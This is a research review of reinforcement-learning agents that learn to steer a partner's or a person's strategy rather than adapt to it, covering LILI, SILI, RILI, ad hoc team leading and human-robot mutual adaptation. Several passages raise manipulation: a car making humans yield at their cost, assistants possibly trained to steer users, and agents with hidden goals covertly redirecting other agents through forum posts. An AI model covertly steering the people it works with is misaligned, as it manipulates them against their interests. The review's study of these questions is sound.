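# Agents that learn to steer a partner's strategy instead of adapting to it

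## Adapting to a partner and steering one

In machine learning, an agent is a system that chooses actions and receives a numerical score, called the reward, for their results. Many agents act alongside others. An autonomous car shares the road with human drivers, a robot arm passes objects to a worker, and a chatbot may talk with the same person every day for a year. The other party, human or artificial, is called the partner. The agent's reward depends on what the partner does, but the agent does not control the partner directly.

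An agent that meets the same partner repeatedly can adapt to the partner or steer it. To adapt, the agent takes the partner's present strategy as given and chooses the best response to it. To steer, it chooses actions because they change the partner's later strategy toward one that earns the agent more. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, give the example of an autonomous car that has to slow the traffic behind it near construction zones and meets the same commuter every day. If the car brakes for no visible reason, the commuter learns to overtake it. A car that adapts to such a driver slows gradually, to keep the driver behind it for as long as possible. A car that steers the driver's strategy builds up trust first, so that the driver will stay behind it when it needs to slow traffic.

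### The terms

A policy is a rule that maps situations to actions, and training an agent means changing its policy so that it collects more reward. A best response is the policy that earns the most reward against a particular partner strategy. How much the future counts depends on the horizon, which is the number of steps over which the agent adds up reward, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so a reward of 1 three steps from now counts as γ³. An objective is myopic if it counts only the reward within the current step or interaction, so the agent earns nothing from later changes in its partner's behavior.

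The agent sees what the partner does and has to guess the disposition behind it. Xie and colleagues call a compact description of that disposition the latent strategy, z ("latent" because the agent never observes it). For the commuter, z might take two values, "follows the car" and "overtakes it". The strategy stays constant during one encounter and may change before the next, depending partly on what the car did.

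Many of the strategies that partners settle on are conventions. The philosopher David Lewis analysed a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Convention*, 2007). Driving on the right, the standard example, is arbitrary because driving on the left would also have worked, and it perpetuates itself because nobody gains by being the only one to change sides. Game theorists call a situation where nobody gains by changing alone a Nash equilibrium. An agent that only plays best responses will therefore stay in whatever convention it finds, good or bad.

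Much work on human-AI collaboration aims to build agents that adapt to their partners. In *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021) use a small game in which two players each pull one of four levers and score only if both pull the same lever and it carries a prize. If only one lever carries a prize, the rules settle the choice, but if two do, the pair's choice between them is a convention. The agent's neural network has one module for the task and a separate module for each partner, so with a new partner it can keep what it has learned about the levers and relearn only the convention. The model treats the partner's convention as a fixed function that the agent cannot alter, which rules out steering.

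Proposing a convention to a partner is a small attempt to steer them, and it fails if the partner's strategy does not respond to it. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of language models and mixed pairs. In the mixed pairs, the human often proposed a convention that the model did not adopt.

### An example with two conventions

Suppose two parties each choose convention A or B in every round. Each earns 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ.

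| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 1 each | 0 each |
| **Agent plays B** | 0 each | 2 each |

The partner is used to playing A. It switches to B for good once it has seen the agent play B three times. We assume for now that the agent knows this, although a real agent could rarely be sure that its partner would switch at all.

Over ten rounds without discounting, an agent that adapts plays A every time and earns 10. An agent that steers plays B from the first round, earning nothing for three rounds and 2 in each of the remaining seven, for a total of 14. The partner earns as much as the agent in each case because their payoffs are equal. Steering therefore gains each of them 4 over the default course, in which the agent only adapts. If their payoffs were unequal, steering could benefit the agent and leave the partner worse off.

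The gain from steering depends on how many rounds the pair plays. After six rounds both agents have earned 6, so steering earns more only if the pair plays at least seven. The gain depends just as much on how quickly the partner changes strategy. If the partner needed five B moves to change, the steering agent would have 10 after ten rounds, the same as an adapting agent, and with a slower partner it would have less.

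With an endless horizon, the discount factor γ, rather than the number of rounds, determines whether steering is worth more than adapting. Adapting is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − γ). Steering is worth nothing for three rounds and 2 a round after that, which sums to 2γ³/(1 − γ). Steering is therefore worth more when 2γ³ > 1, or when γ is above about 0.79. At γ = 0.9, adapting is worth 10 and steering about 14.6. At γ = 0.7, adapting is worth about 3.3 and steering about 2.3. If the partner needed ten B moves, γ would have to exceed about 0.93.

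Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, see this as a general weakness of discounted objectives. Such an objective has an effective horizon of only about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is just under five rounds at the threshold in the example, and they call it myopic too, in a wider sense than the one above. They propose maximising the average reward per step over an infinite horizon instead, which weights early and late steps equally. Adapting then scores 1 and steering scores 2, however many B moves the partner needs, provided the number is finite. But this objective alone does not distinguish a partner that switches after three rounds from one that switches after three million, so their practical method also counts the rewards along the way.

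A myopic agent never steers. Whenever its partner plays A, it also plays A, because that earns 1 and playing B earns 0. Knowing the partner's switching rule makes no difference, since the agent's objective excludes the reward that the switch would bring. An agent with a long enough horizon steers without any special motive to influence its partner, because steering earns a total of 14, compared with 10 for not steering.

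The example also shows why the latent strategy can include more than the partner's current move. The partner's moves look the same in the first three rounds, since it plays A each time, but it gets one step closer to switching with each round. Predicting the next round therefore requires distinguishing four values: A with no B moves seen, A with one, A with two, and B.

Gold and Colman (2018) argue in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that best-response reasoning alone gives neither player a reason to choose B, the better option in this payoff table, which they call Hi-Lo. Playing B is best only if the other player can be expected to play B, and the other player faces the same difficulty. Yet in experiments they cite, virtually everyone chose the better option. The partner in the example, who does not move to B unprompted, is therefore more like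 a person with an old habit, or a machine built around the other convention, than a person meeting the game for the first time.

### A formal definition of influence

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, define influence for a robot and a human whose rewards both depend on what the other does. The two interact over H time steps, which may consist of N separate encounters of T steps each, so that H = N · T. The robot begins with an initial policy and the human with a baseline policy. A new robot policy is influential if

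1. its expected cumulative reward is higher than that of the robot's initial policy, and
2. the human follows a policy different from the baseline when interacting with it.

In the example, the initial policy is to play A throughout, which earns 10, and the new policy is to play B throughout, which earns 14. The partner ends up playing B. But Sagheb and colleagues write the human's policy as a function of the whole interaction history, and in that sense the example's partner never changes its policy, because it follows the rule "A until three B moves, then B" from beginning to end. The second condition holds only if "policy" means how the partner currently behaves, which is what the latent strategy describes.

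The definition leaves out the human's welfare. The set-up gives the human a reward function, but neither condition refers to it. This matters in one of the paper's driving studies, where the autonomous car scored higher the more slowly the human drove, while the human earned points for making progress along the lane. A car that gets the human to yield in that study meets the definition of influence, and the human earns fewer points as a result. Sagheb and colleagues warn that cars that keep merging in front of people may make those people more aggressive drivers. Still, leaving welfare out of the definition has an advantage, since it lets an observer establish that influence took place before arguing about whether it did any good.

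### Side effects, bonuses and open advice

Nearly everything an agent does near people changes their behaviour, but most of this is not steering. Sagheb and colleagues try to exclude incidental changes by requiring that the robot's reward go up. Their two conditions do not fully exclude them, because they do not require the higher reward to come from the change in the human. For example, a delivery robot might find a shorter route, and pedestrians might start to avoid that street. Both conditions hold, since the robot earns more and the people behave differently, but the robot would have taken the shorter route even if nobody had moved. A stricter test is whether the agent would still choose the same action if the partner's later strategy were fixed. In the two-convention example it would not, because playing B earns nothing against a partner that can never leave A.

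Experimenters need a counterpart to that test because partners also change for ordinary reasons. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) provides one for pairs of AI research agents. Its baseline condition measures how often the second agent changes direction when the first has its own research direction but no aim to redirect the second. In another condition, the first agent has a hidden goal of redirecting the second, and only the excess over the baseline rate is evidence of steering.

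Some researchers reward influence itself. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) gave an agent a bonus, on top of its ordinary reward, for changing what a second agent was likely to do. They measured the change by comparing the second agent's likely behavior after the first agent's actual move with its average likely behavior across the moves the first agent might have made instead. The bonus grew with the size of the change, whatever its direction. Cooperation rose in both of their test games, but Jaques and colleagues note that agents may also be able to influence others in a non-cooperative way.

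Later work has tried to tie the bonus to results. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) observe that influence alone need not help the task, and they add a separate reward for moments when a team's play comes to resemble that of higher-scoring teams in a reference pool. They also describe a cruder bonus in a cooking game, where agents that earned extra reward for every handoff could fall into passing items back and forth without advancing the task. Steering, as the term is used here, arises from the ordinary reward without any such bonus.

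Open advice is another approach. If the agent in the example could talk, it could tell the partner that B has the higher payoff and suggest that both play it. If the partner agreed at once, they would avoid the three mismatches and each score 20 over ten rounds. The partner would also have reason to believe the suggestion in this game, because an agent that meant to play A would want its partner to play A too.

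That is not true of every game. Gold and Colman report an argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann about the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters earn 9 each if both hunt the stag and 7 each if both hunt hares. If they split up, the hare hunter earns 8 and the stag hunter earns nothing. Each hunter earns more when the other hunts the stag, whatever they plan to do themselves, so saying "let us hunt the stag" reveals nothing about the speaker's plans.

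Advice differs from steering in that the partner can see what the adviser proposes and turn it down. Jaques and colleagues rely on something similar when they reward agents for influential messages. The listener can ignore a message, and since it learns only from its own reward, it should end up responding only to messages that help it. This argument is sound for a listener that has many rounds to learn which messages help, but much weaker for a person who has to decide on the spot whether a claim is true. Influence through words can still be steering. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, agents with a hidden goal try to redirect others through forum posts, under instructions not to reveal that they are doing so.

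The two-convention example leaves out most of what makes steering difficult and worrying. An agent may have to learn a partner's switching rule from the partner's moves alone, and decide when to lead without knowing whether the partner will follow. The problem may change when the partner is itself a learner, or a person who notices the pattern and begins to resist. Once the payoffs are unequal, we also have to ask who gains, when steering becomes manipulation, and how to count gains and losses if the partner's wants have changed too. All of these questions apply to AI assistants, because their developers can train them on whole conversations as well as on single replies. We then need to know whether such training rewards an assistant for steering its user, whether assistants do so, and what would be lost by stopping them.

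## Learning how a partner's strategy responds to the agent

In the two-convention example, the agent knew its partner's switching rule from the start. A robot that meets a new driver or co-worker has to learn that person's rule. It observes its own situation, actions and rewards, but sometimes not what the partner is doing. Xie and colleagues built LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), a method that learns the rule from those data alone. Of its two main successors, SILI changes the reward and RILI changes the assumptions about the partner. All three methods learn the partner's latent dynamics, the rule by which the partner's latent strategy changes in response to what the agent does.

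### A chain of encounters with a hidden parameter

The usual model of a single agent's task is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward rule gives the score. A hidden-parameter Markov decision process adds one quantity that the agent cannot observe, which stays constant for the whole episode and affects both rules. In LILI this quantity is the partner's latent strategy z, so the partner becomes part of the agent's environment. For example, when the car brakes, it slows the traffic behind if the commuter's z is to follow the car, but has nobody to slow if z is to overtake it.

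Repeated encounters form a sequence of these processes, each lasting H steps. In interaction i the partner follows strategy zᵢ, and the agent keeps a record τᵢ of its own states, actions and rewards. Between interactions the strategy changes:

zᵢ₊₁ ~ f( · | zᵢ, τᵢ)

The next strategy is a random draw from a distribution f, called the latent dynamics, which depends on the present strategy and on what happened in the encounter, τᵢ. Steering is possible because τᵢ contains the agent's own actions. LILAC, an earlier method that Xie and colleagues use for comparison, leaves τᵢ out, so its agent can forecast how the strategy will drift but does not model how its own actions could change it.

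### The two objectives

Nobody tells the agent what the partner's strategy was, so it has no correct answers to learn from. LILI gets around this by training two neural networks together. The encoder reads the record of the last interaction, τᵢ₋₁, and turns it into a short list of numbers (eight in the experiments) that serves as the prediction of zᵢ. The decoder takes those numbers, together with the state and action at each step of interaction i, and has to predict the next state and the reward. Training adjusts both networks to

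maximise Σᵢ Σₜ log p(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, τᵢ₋₁),

where t counts the steps within an interaction and p is the probability that the two networks together assigned to what actually happened. Suppose the agent is chasing a target it cannot see, and its reward is higher the closer it gets. The decoder can predict those rewards only if the encoder's numbers contain the target's next position. The encoder therefore has to learn how the target moves from one interaction to the next, although the agent never sees it move.

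The other half of LILI is a policy π(a | s, zᵢ), which chooses actions given the current state and the predicted strategy. Its objective is to

maximise Σᵢ γⁱ · E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, zᵢ) ].

The inner sum is the reward from one interaction, and E is its expected value. The outer sum adds these expected rewards over all interactions, with a discount of γ for each one that passes. Because of the outer sum, an action that lowers the reward in this interaction can still be worth taking if it leads to a better zᵢ₊₁. Otherwise the agent would just adapt, playing a best response to the strategy it predicts. Steering comes entirely from the outer sum, and neither objective contains a bonus for influence like the one Jaques and colleagues used.

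LILI learns to steer its partner by trial and error, without simulating the partner's reactions in advance. It trains the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm in which one network, the critic, estimates the future reward that follows each action, and another, the actor, learns to choose actions with high estimates. The critic gradually learns which behaviour tends to precede high-reward interactions. The predicted z helps because the same action may succeed with one partner strategy and fail with another.

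### The same agent without the later reward

To isolate the effect of steering, Xie and colleagues trained a second version, LILI (no influence), that maximises only the reward of the current interaction. It has the same encoder and decoder as the full version, so it can predict the partner in the same way. Any difference in how the two behave toward the partner should come from the full version also counting reward from later interactions.

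The clearest example is a simulated chase in which the agent, a point moving on a plane, cannot see its target, which sits on a circle. If the agent ends a round inside the circle, the target moves 0.2 radians clockwise before the next round. If the agent ends outside, the target moves the same distance counterclockwise. The agent always starts off-centre, so it can reach some parts of the circle sooner than others. LILAC, the best of the earlier methods in this task, went to the middle of the circle, a safe choice for an agent that cannot tell where the target is. LILI (no influence) predicted the target's position and went straight to it. The full LILI learned to stop slightly short of the target in some rounds and slightly past it in others, so that the target stepped back and forth near the agent's starting point. This made the agent a little less accurate in each round but shortened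 its trip in every later one.

The two versions performed equally well in three other simulations. In a landing task, the landing pad alternated between two places whatever the agent did, so the agent could not influence it. In two driving tasks, the other car responded by moving into the lane where the agent had last passed, but no lane was better for the agent than another. An agent gains from steering only if its partner responds to it and some of the partner's possible strategies are better for the agent than others.

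Xie and colleagues then had two robot arms play air hockey. The opponent shot left, middle or right, and always aimed its next shot away from where the agent had last blocked. The agent earned 1 for each block and another 1 if the shot came from the left, minus a penalty for being far from the puck. It blocked 18% of shots when it moved at random and 44% after training with plain SAC, which learned to guard one half of the table. LILI blocked 91%. Most of that improvement probably comes from predicting the opponent's shots, which the myopic version, LILI (no influence), also does. The evidence of steering is that the opponent shot left 41% of the time against LILI, but equally often in all three directions against LILI (no influence). The average reward per interaction was 1.15 for LILI and 1.0 for LILI (no influence), each give or take 0.05.

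Under its rule, the opponent could not shoot the same way twice in a row, so no agent could have made it shoot left more than half the time. The shift from 33%, an even spread, to 41% was therefore about half of the largest possible increase. LILI achieved it by getting the opponent to alternate between left and middle.

The way LILI steered its opponent may also explain why it failed with people. The opponent's rule was to shoot left after the agent blocked a middle shot while standing a little too far to the right, so the agent had to stand slightly off the puck's line to steer the opponent. Xie and colleagues report that LILI learned to block with the edges of its paddle, and that it missed more often when humans shot imperfectly. They had hoped to run a study with ten or more human players, but the pandemic delayed access to the laboratory and a pilot showed that the steering policy was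 too brittle.

The only reported human test used LILI (no influence), the myopic version. An expert player, who also aimed away from the last block, practised for ten minutes and then took 40 shots at each agent. LILI (no influence) blocked 29 and plain SAC blocked 18. This is evidence that the learned model can predict a person, but it comes from a single player following a known rule and doesn't show whether LILI can steer a person.

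### Noise and memory

Some of LILI's limits show up even in simulation. In the chase, where rewards are negative and values closer to zero are better, LILI scored −0.72 against the regular target and −1.72 when the target's step varied randomly with a standard deviation as large as the step itself. Plain SAC scored about −5.05, so LILI coped well with noise. It had more trouble with a target that had a long memory. Xie and colleagues made the target respond to where the agent had ended most of the last N interactions, and gave the encoder all N records:

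| Interactions the target remembers | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LILI's final reward** | −0.72 | −0.90 | −1.74 | −3.23 | −3.05 | −4.49 |

At eleven interactions, LILI did little better than SAC, which scored −5.16 in this experiment. Xie and colleagues expect people to rely on short histories, because human memory and reasoning are limited.

Memory also matters in the two-convention example, because the partner counts B moves and the record of one mismatched round does not reveal the count. The latent dynamics f could represent the count because they depend on both the previous strategy and the last record. But LILI's standard encoder omits the previous strategy, on the assumption that the last record usually reveals it. Here it does not, so the encoder would need the last three rounds as input.

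### SILI: a reward for keeping the partner steady

Learning how a partner moves among many strategies takes a lot of data, and the agent also has to learn a good response to each strategy. In *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021) propose that the agent get its partner to settle on one strategy, so that it only has to learn how to respond to that one. They compare this to a volleyball player who steps back from a ball falling between her and a teammate, so that the teammate knows to take it.

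Their method, Stable Influencing of Latent Intent (SILI), keeps LILI's encoder and decoder but changes the reward to

R_total = (1 − β) · R_task + β · R_stable,

where R_stable is minus the distance between the partner's last two predicted strategies. In most of their tasks Wang and colleagues sorted strategies into discrete groups, so the stability reward was 0 if the group stayed the same and −1 if it changed. This gave a more consistent signal than measuring distances between lists of numbers. In a test on one task, values of β between 0.4 and 0.8 worked best. Below that range the agent did not learn to stabilise its partner, and above it the agent neglected the task.

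SILI gives the agent a bonus, which LILI does not. The bonus rewards the agent for keeping its partner's strategy from changing, whereas the one used by Jaques and colleagues rewarded an agent for changing what another agent did. In seven simulated tasks, SILI mostly matched an "oracle" agent that could see the partner's strategy. In a driving task, it was the only method that learned to avoid every collision. The slower car in that task kept to the right if the agent had passed early on the left, and otherwise tried to cut the agent off. SILI learned to pass early on the left every time, which established a convention.

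A communication task shows that an agent can fail to learn to steer even when the ordinary reward favours steering, which is why a bonus can help. A speaker named one of three goals in a code that could change between interactions unless the agent had made a detour past the speaker. SILI learned to take the detour after about 250 interactions. LILI learned to take it after about 1,250 but then stopped taking it, because the detour reduced its reward immediately, while a steady code helped only after the agent had had time to learn it.

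The bonus rewards stability, but a steady partner is not always the most useful one. Wang and colleagues state that stabilising should do no harm in the long run if the partner can settle on a strategy that is worth at least as much to the agent as any other. LILI's solutions in the chase and in air hockey both depend on a partner that keeps changing in a predictable way, so the stability reward would penalise them. In the two-convention example, the bonus is the same for A and B once the partner has settled on either, so only the task reward gives the agent a reason to prefer B.

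### RILI: partners who respond by different rules

LILI and SILI both assume that every partner changes strategy by the same rule. If one driver backs off when a car merges and another speeds up, a single learned f has to fit both. *Robustly Influencing Latent Intent* (RILI; Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) drops this assumption. Its encoder reads the last four interactions instead of one to work out which rule the current partner is following. The agent trains with several partners who switch without warning, and its objective is the total reward across all of them.

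When a partner follows an unfamiliar rule, Parekh and colleagues keep the policy fixed and retrain only the encoder and decoder. The agent then uses the decoder to predict the reward that each of a set of its past trajectories would get with the new partner, and carries out the one with the highest prediction. This saves time because a robot that has learned to push blocks across a table does not have to relearn that skill for each new person.

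They tested this version with 18 people. A robot arm pushed four coloured blocks toward a participant, who picked them up and built a tower. The robot's reward was higher the closer the tower came to a target order that participants did not know. Participants were told to build from the top down, from the middle out or from the ends in, and the robot had never trained on the last of these. Over 35 towers per person, RILI reached higher rewards than SILI in all three groups. RILI learned to space the blocks out so that people picked them up in the order needed for the target tower. SILI often left all four at a similar distance, and people then stacked them at random.

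These results show a robot learning how a person responds, but they are weaker evidence of steering. The robot pushed the blocks, the person built the tower and the robot received its reward, all within one interaction, so a robot with a myopic objective would have had the same reason to space out the blocks. The experimenters also gave the participants their building rules, which were not supposed to change.

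*Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022) presents a second version of RILI that represents the partner's strategy separately from the rule the partner uses to change it. One encoder infers the strategy z, and another infers the rule p from the last four strategies. The policy receives both, along with a measure of how uncertain the predictions are. In a version of the chase where the target's rule changed at random about 300 times over 30,000 interactions, RILI performed nearly as well as the oracle. LILI and SILI did no better than plain SAC, which tends to go to the centre of the circle and wait.

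Parekh and Losey also derive a guarantee for partners the agent has not met. If the agent stops learning after training with N rules, then with probability at least 1 − δ its average cost (its reward with the sign reversed, scaled to lie between 0 and 1) over the whole population of rules is at most

measured cost + √[ (KL + log(2√N / δ)) / 2N ],

where KL measures how far training has moved the agent's predictions from their starting distribution. The added term generally shrinks as N grows, so practice with more partners gives a tighter guarantee. But the guarantee holds only for new partners who come from the same population as the old ones. When Parekh and Losey took four new rules from people's own suggestions for evading the agent, RILI's performance fell at first. It recovered over the next 1,000 interactions, which is quick for a simulation and far too slow for most people.

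The best evidence in this group of papers that such an agent can steer people comes from Parekh and Losey's game of tag. Twenty-two participants hid on a circle while the agent tried to reach them, for a total of 15,000 rounds with each method. RILI caught people 37% more often than LILI did. The agent always started in the upper half of the circle, so it benefited when people hid there. People who ignored the agent would have hidden there about half the time. Over the last 1,000 rounds, people hid in the upper half significantly more often against RILI than against LILI. However, Parekh and Losey did not test a myopic version of RILI, so we cannot tell whether the agent drew people there to do better in later rounds or the shift was a side effect of chasing them well.

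### What a latent model leaves out

The encoder learns whatever helps predict the agent's own states and rewards, and nothing in its training pushes it to learn anything else about the partner. If a commuter keeps following the autonomous car but resents it more each day, z can stay the same as long as the driving does. The partner's own reward does not appear in either of LILI's objectives.

The model also needs a partner whose behaviour fits a compact description and changes in a regular way. Xie and colleagues note that this may not hold if the partner is itself a reinforcement learning agent. Other methods handle that case by using the gradients of the partner's learning. Few people will play thousands of rounds with an untrained robot, so some researchers learn from existing records of human play.

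An encoder can also misidentify the strategy of a person whose behaviour differs from its training data. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) gives this as a reason not to rely on one to identify new partners. Its agent learns a space of strategies in advance and groups them into clusters. When it meets someone new, it uses each cluster to predict the person's next action and gives more weight to the clusters that predict correctly. The weights can shift quickly if the person changes strategy, which the paper notes may happen because of the agent's influence. But the agent uses this estimate of the person's strategy only to find a best response, so a latent-strategy model can be used for adapting as well as for steering.

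RILI can notice that a partner has started to respond by a new rule, but it treats the change as random. It has no model of how its own behaviour might have caused the change. Sagheb and colleagues argue that it often does, and they add a second layer to the model:

zₜ₊₁ = g_short(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ, zₜ, φₜ)

φₜ₊₁ = g_long(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ, φₜ)

Here a is the robot's action, b is the human's, and φ is the set of rules the human uses to choose the next strategy. A driver's φ might start as "slow down when the car merges" and become "speed up to keep it out" after many merges. LILI is the special case in which φ never changes. Sagheb and colleagues show that methods of this type also simplify the problem by having the robot act as if it will learn the human's hidden state at the next step. Such a robot has no reason to do anything just to find out how the human will respond.

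The researchers compared their two-layer model with RILI's approach on simulated humans who changed their rules in response to the robot. Over 100 interactions with each of 50 such humans, the two-layer model influenced them more often in all three test environments. The agent using RILI's approach had to start learning again whenever the rules changed. Both agents could see the human's position, which often revealed the current strategy, so the test mainly measured how well they learned how strategies change. The test also favored the two-layer model, because the researchers had programmed the humans to change in the way that model describes. Real people may change in other ways, or stop responding altogether.

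*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) applies the same two layers to cars that repeatedly negotiate lane changes. Here φ is the human driver's overall impression of the autonomous car, on a scale from 0 (assertive) to 1 (defensive). φ builds up slowly over many encounters, while z can change quickly. Because φ affects the driver's actions only through z, it is hard to infer. A driver may come to see the car as assertive well before driving any differently, and until then the car has little evidence of how its behaviour has affected the driver.

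## Deciding whether to lead or to follow

Methods such as LILI and RILI learn a partner's latent dynamics over thousands of interactions. An agent that has ten rounds with a stranger must decide much sooner, often before it knows whether the stranger can change at all. We can add this doubt to the two-convention example. Suppose the partner switches to B for good after three B moves with probability p, and otherwise plays A forever. Over ten rounds, following still earns 10, and leading still earns 14 if the partner switches. If the partner does not, the agent goes back to A after its three B moves and earns 7. Trying to lead is better on average when

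14p + 7(1 − p) > 10,

which means p > 3/7, or about 43%.

The 3 is the number of points the agent loses by trying to lead, one in each of three rounds, whether or not the partner can change. The 7 is the number it gains if the partner does change, one in each of the seven remaining rounds. In a game of n rounds the threshold is 3/(n − 3), so it falls to about 18% over twenty rounds and 3% over a hundred. A better convention also lowers the threshold. If both players earned 5 from B, the agent would gain four points a round, and the threshold over ten rounds would be 3/28, or about 11%.

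Much depends on how readily the agent gives up. An agent that kept playing B to the end would earn 14 with a flexible partner and nothing with a rigid one, so leading would be worthwhile only if p exceeded 5/7. The calculation also assumes that three unanswered B moves are enough to show whether the partner is rigid and that a failed attempt does no lasting damage, though either assumption can be false.

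### Leading a partner whose rule is known

Early theoretical work assumed that the partner would adapt and studied how best to lead it. In *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team*, Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein (2009) studied agents that have to cooperate without having trained together or being able to talk. One of their examples is a new trading program that has to work with an old one that the firm cannot easily modify. In their model, the teammate assumes that the agent will keep playing each move as often as it did over its last few moves, and chooses the best response.

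The partner in the two-convention example could be a teammate of this kind with a memory of eight moves. After two B moves it sees six As and two Bs, so it expects 6/8 from playing A and 2 × 2/8 = 4/8 from playing B. After the third B move it expects 5/8 from A and 6/8 from B, so it switches to B.

With more than two options, the agent also has to choose a route. In one of Stone and colleagues' games both players receive the same payoff:

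| | Partner plays 0 | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays 0** | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent plays 1** | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| **Agent plays 2** | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The pair has been playing 0 and earning 25, and the partner responds only to the agent's last move. If the agent jumps straight to 2, the pair earns 0 once and 40 from then on. If the agent goes by way of 1, the pair earns 10, then 33, then 40. Measured against 40 a round, the jump loses 40 points and the detour loses 30 + 7 = 37, so the slower route is better. If the partner remembers three moves, the agent has to repeat itself before the partner reacts. The jump then loses 80 and the detour 81, so jumping is slightly better. (Stone and colleagues print a wider gap because they enter the same opening loss as 15 in one sum and 25 in the other.)

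They also generated random games to see how often the route matters when the partner remembers one move. A gradual route was best from at least one starting point in 44 of 1,000 games with three options each, and in 928 of 1,000 with ten options each. Planning becomes much harder as the partner's memory grows. In under 30 seconds on a laptop, their program could solve a game with 60 options each if the partner remembered one move, but only four options each if the partner remembered five.

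All these plans assume that the agent knows the teammate's rule for certain and that the game lasts long enough to make up for the early losses. If the teammate always plays 0, the agent can do no better than to play 0 too.

In *Modeling Uncertainty in Leading Ad Hoc Teams*, Agmon, Barrett and Stone (2014) dropped the assumption that the agent knows whether a teammate is a follower or another agent trying to lead. In a pair, a wrong guess increases the reward lost on the way to the best outcome, but the pair can still reach it. In larger teams, a wrong guess can make the best outcome unreachable. They describe a team of four in which the right first move leads to 20 points a round and the wrong one traps the team at an average of 3.5. If the uncertain teammate is a leader with probability 0.8, the move that suits a leader has an expected long-run value of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 16.7 a round,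 and the move that suits a follower has 6.8. When the choice is irreversible, as it is here, their algorithm compares these long-run values first and considers the reward lost along the way only if they are equal. The 3/7 threshold applies only where the agent can undo a failed attempt.

### Estimating how adaptable a person is

A robot does not know in advance what rule a person follows, and it may lose that person's trust if it insists on its own way. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) gives the example of a person and a robot carrying a table through a door. The robot does better facing the door, because its forward sensor can then detect the door, but the person may prefer the opposite arrangement. If they try to turn the table in different directions, it does not move.

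In the bounded-memory adaptation model, people choose among a few "modes", here the two directions of turning. The person infers the robot's mode from the last k steps and switches to it with probability α, the person's adaptability. Someone with α = 0 never switches, and someone with α = 1 switches at the first opportunity. The robot cannot observe α, so it starts with five equally likely values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and updates their probabilities after each step.

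If we ignore a small allowance for random actions, a person with adaptability α refuses to switch with probability 1 − α. After one refusal, the five values of α, from lowest to highest, have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0%, and the average estimate of α drops from 0.5 to 0.25. After a second refusal it is about 0.17. Each refusal therefore makes it a little less worthwhile for the agent to keep trying, whereas in the two-convention example the agent learns nothing until the third B move, when it learns everything.

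The robot's planner looks for the actions with the highest expected total reward, given these probabilities. Learning more about α increases the expected reward because it improves later choices. In the table task, the robot began by turning toward its preferred goal and gave way once it was confident the person would not. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that in a task with several stages, a robot might deliberately disagree with someone at a stage where disagreement loses little reward, even if that person is already doing the right thing, to learn how they will react later.

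The researchers tested the model online with 69 people, who clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. They told participants that the table started slightly turned toward the worse goal, which made that goal look closer, and excluded anyone who still preferred the robot's goal. One group worked with the adaptive robot, and a second worked with a fixed robot that never gave way. The third did "cross-training", in which the person and the robot swap roles so that the robot can learn the person's preference.

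With the adaptive robot, 57% of participants changed to the better goal, compared with 26% after cross-training (p = 0.036). Everyone changed with the fixed robot, because they could not finish the task otherwise. The case for giving way therefore depends on trust, and the evidence for it is weak. Participants rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the fixed one (p = 0.048), but their satisfaction did not differ significantly. About 20% of the comments on the fixed robot were negative, including one that called it "poorly designed".

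The length of the assumed memory, k, also mattered. In a pilot with 30 people and k = 1, the person and the robot kept changing direction at the same time in 23% of cases, like two pedestrians trying to pass each other. When the person went back to their original direction, the robot mistook this for adaptation, because it had been turning that way one step earlier. With k = 3, the robot recognised that the person was not adapting.

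Two further experiments suggest that when a robot gives way, it affects how people treat it later. In the first, 43 people did the table task in two parts, and the robot reset its estimate of α in between. Those who had held out in the first part came to trust the robot more, but only 13% of them changed their strategy in the second. In the other experiment, 58 people did the table task and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Of those who had held out over the table, 79% held out again, while those who had adapted split evenly. One participant explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground."

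Some of these people may have been stubborn, and behaviour in the first task explained only about 12% of the variance in the second. But the comments suggest that some held out because the robot had given way before. The model treats α as a trait of the person, so it cannot represent this effect of the robot's earlier behaviour. A robot that planned over many tasks would have to account for what its partner learns each time it gives way.

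Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, applied the same approach to tasks where only the robot's actions change the physical world. Teams again performed better than when the robot strictly followed the person's preference, and users still trusted the robot highly.

### Learning from partners who can and cannot change

The table-carrying robot's designers gave it a list of modes and the value of each. In *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026), the agent learns through training when to lead. *ConventionPlay* addresses a fault in the usual way of preparing an agent for unfamiliar partners, which is to train it with many partners that each follow one fixed convention. Because none of those partners changes, the agent never learns that leading can work, so it adopts whatever convention its partner follows.

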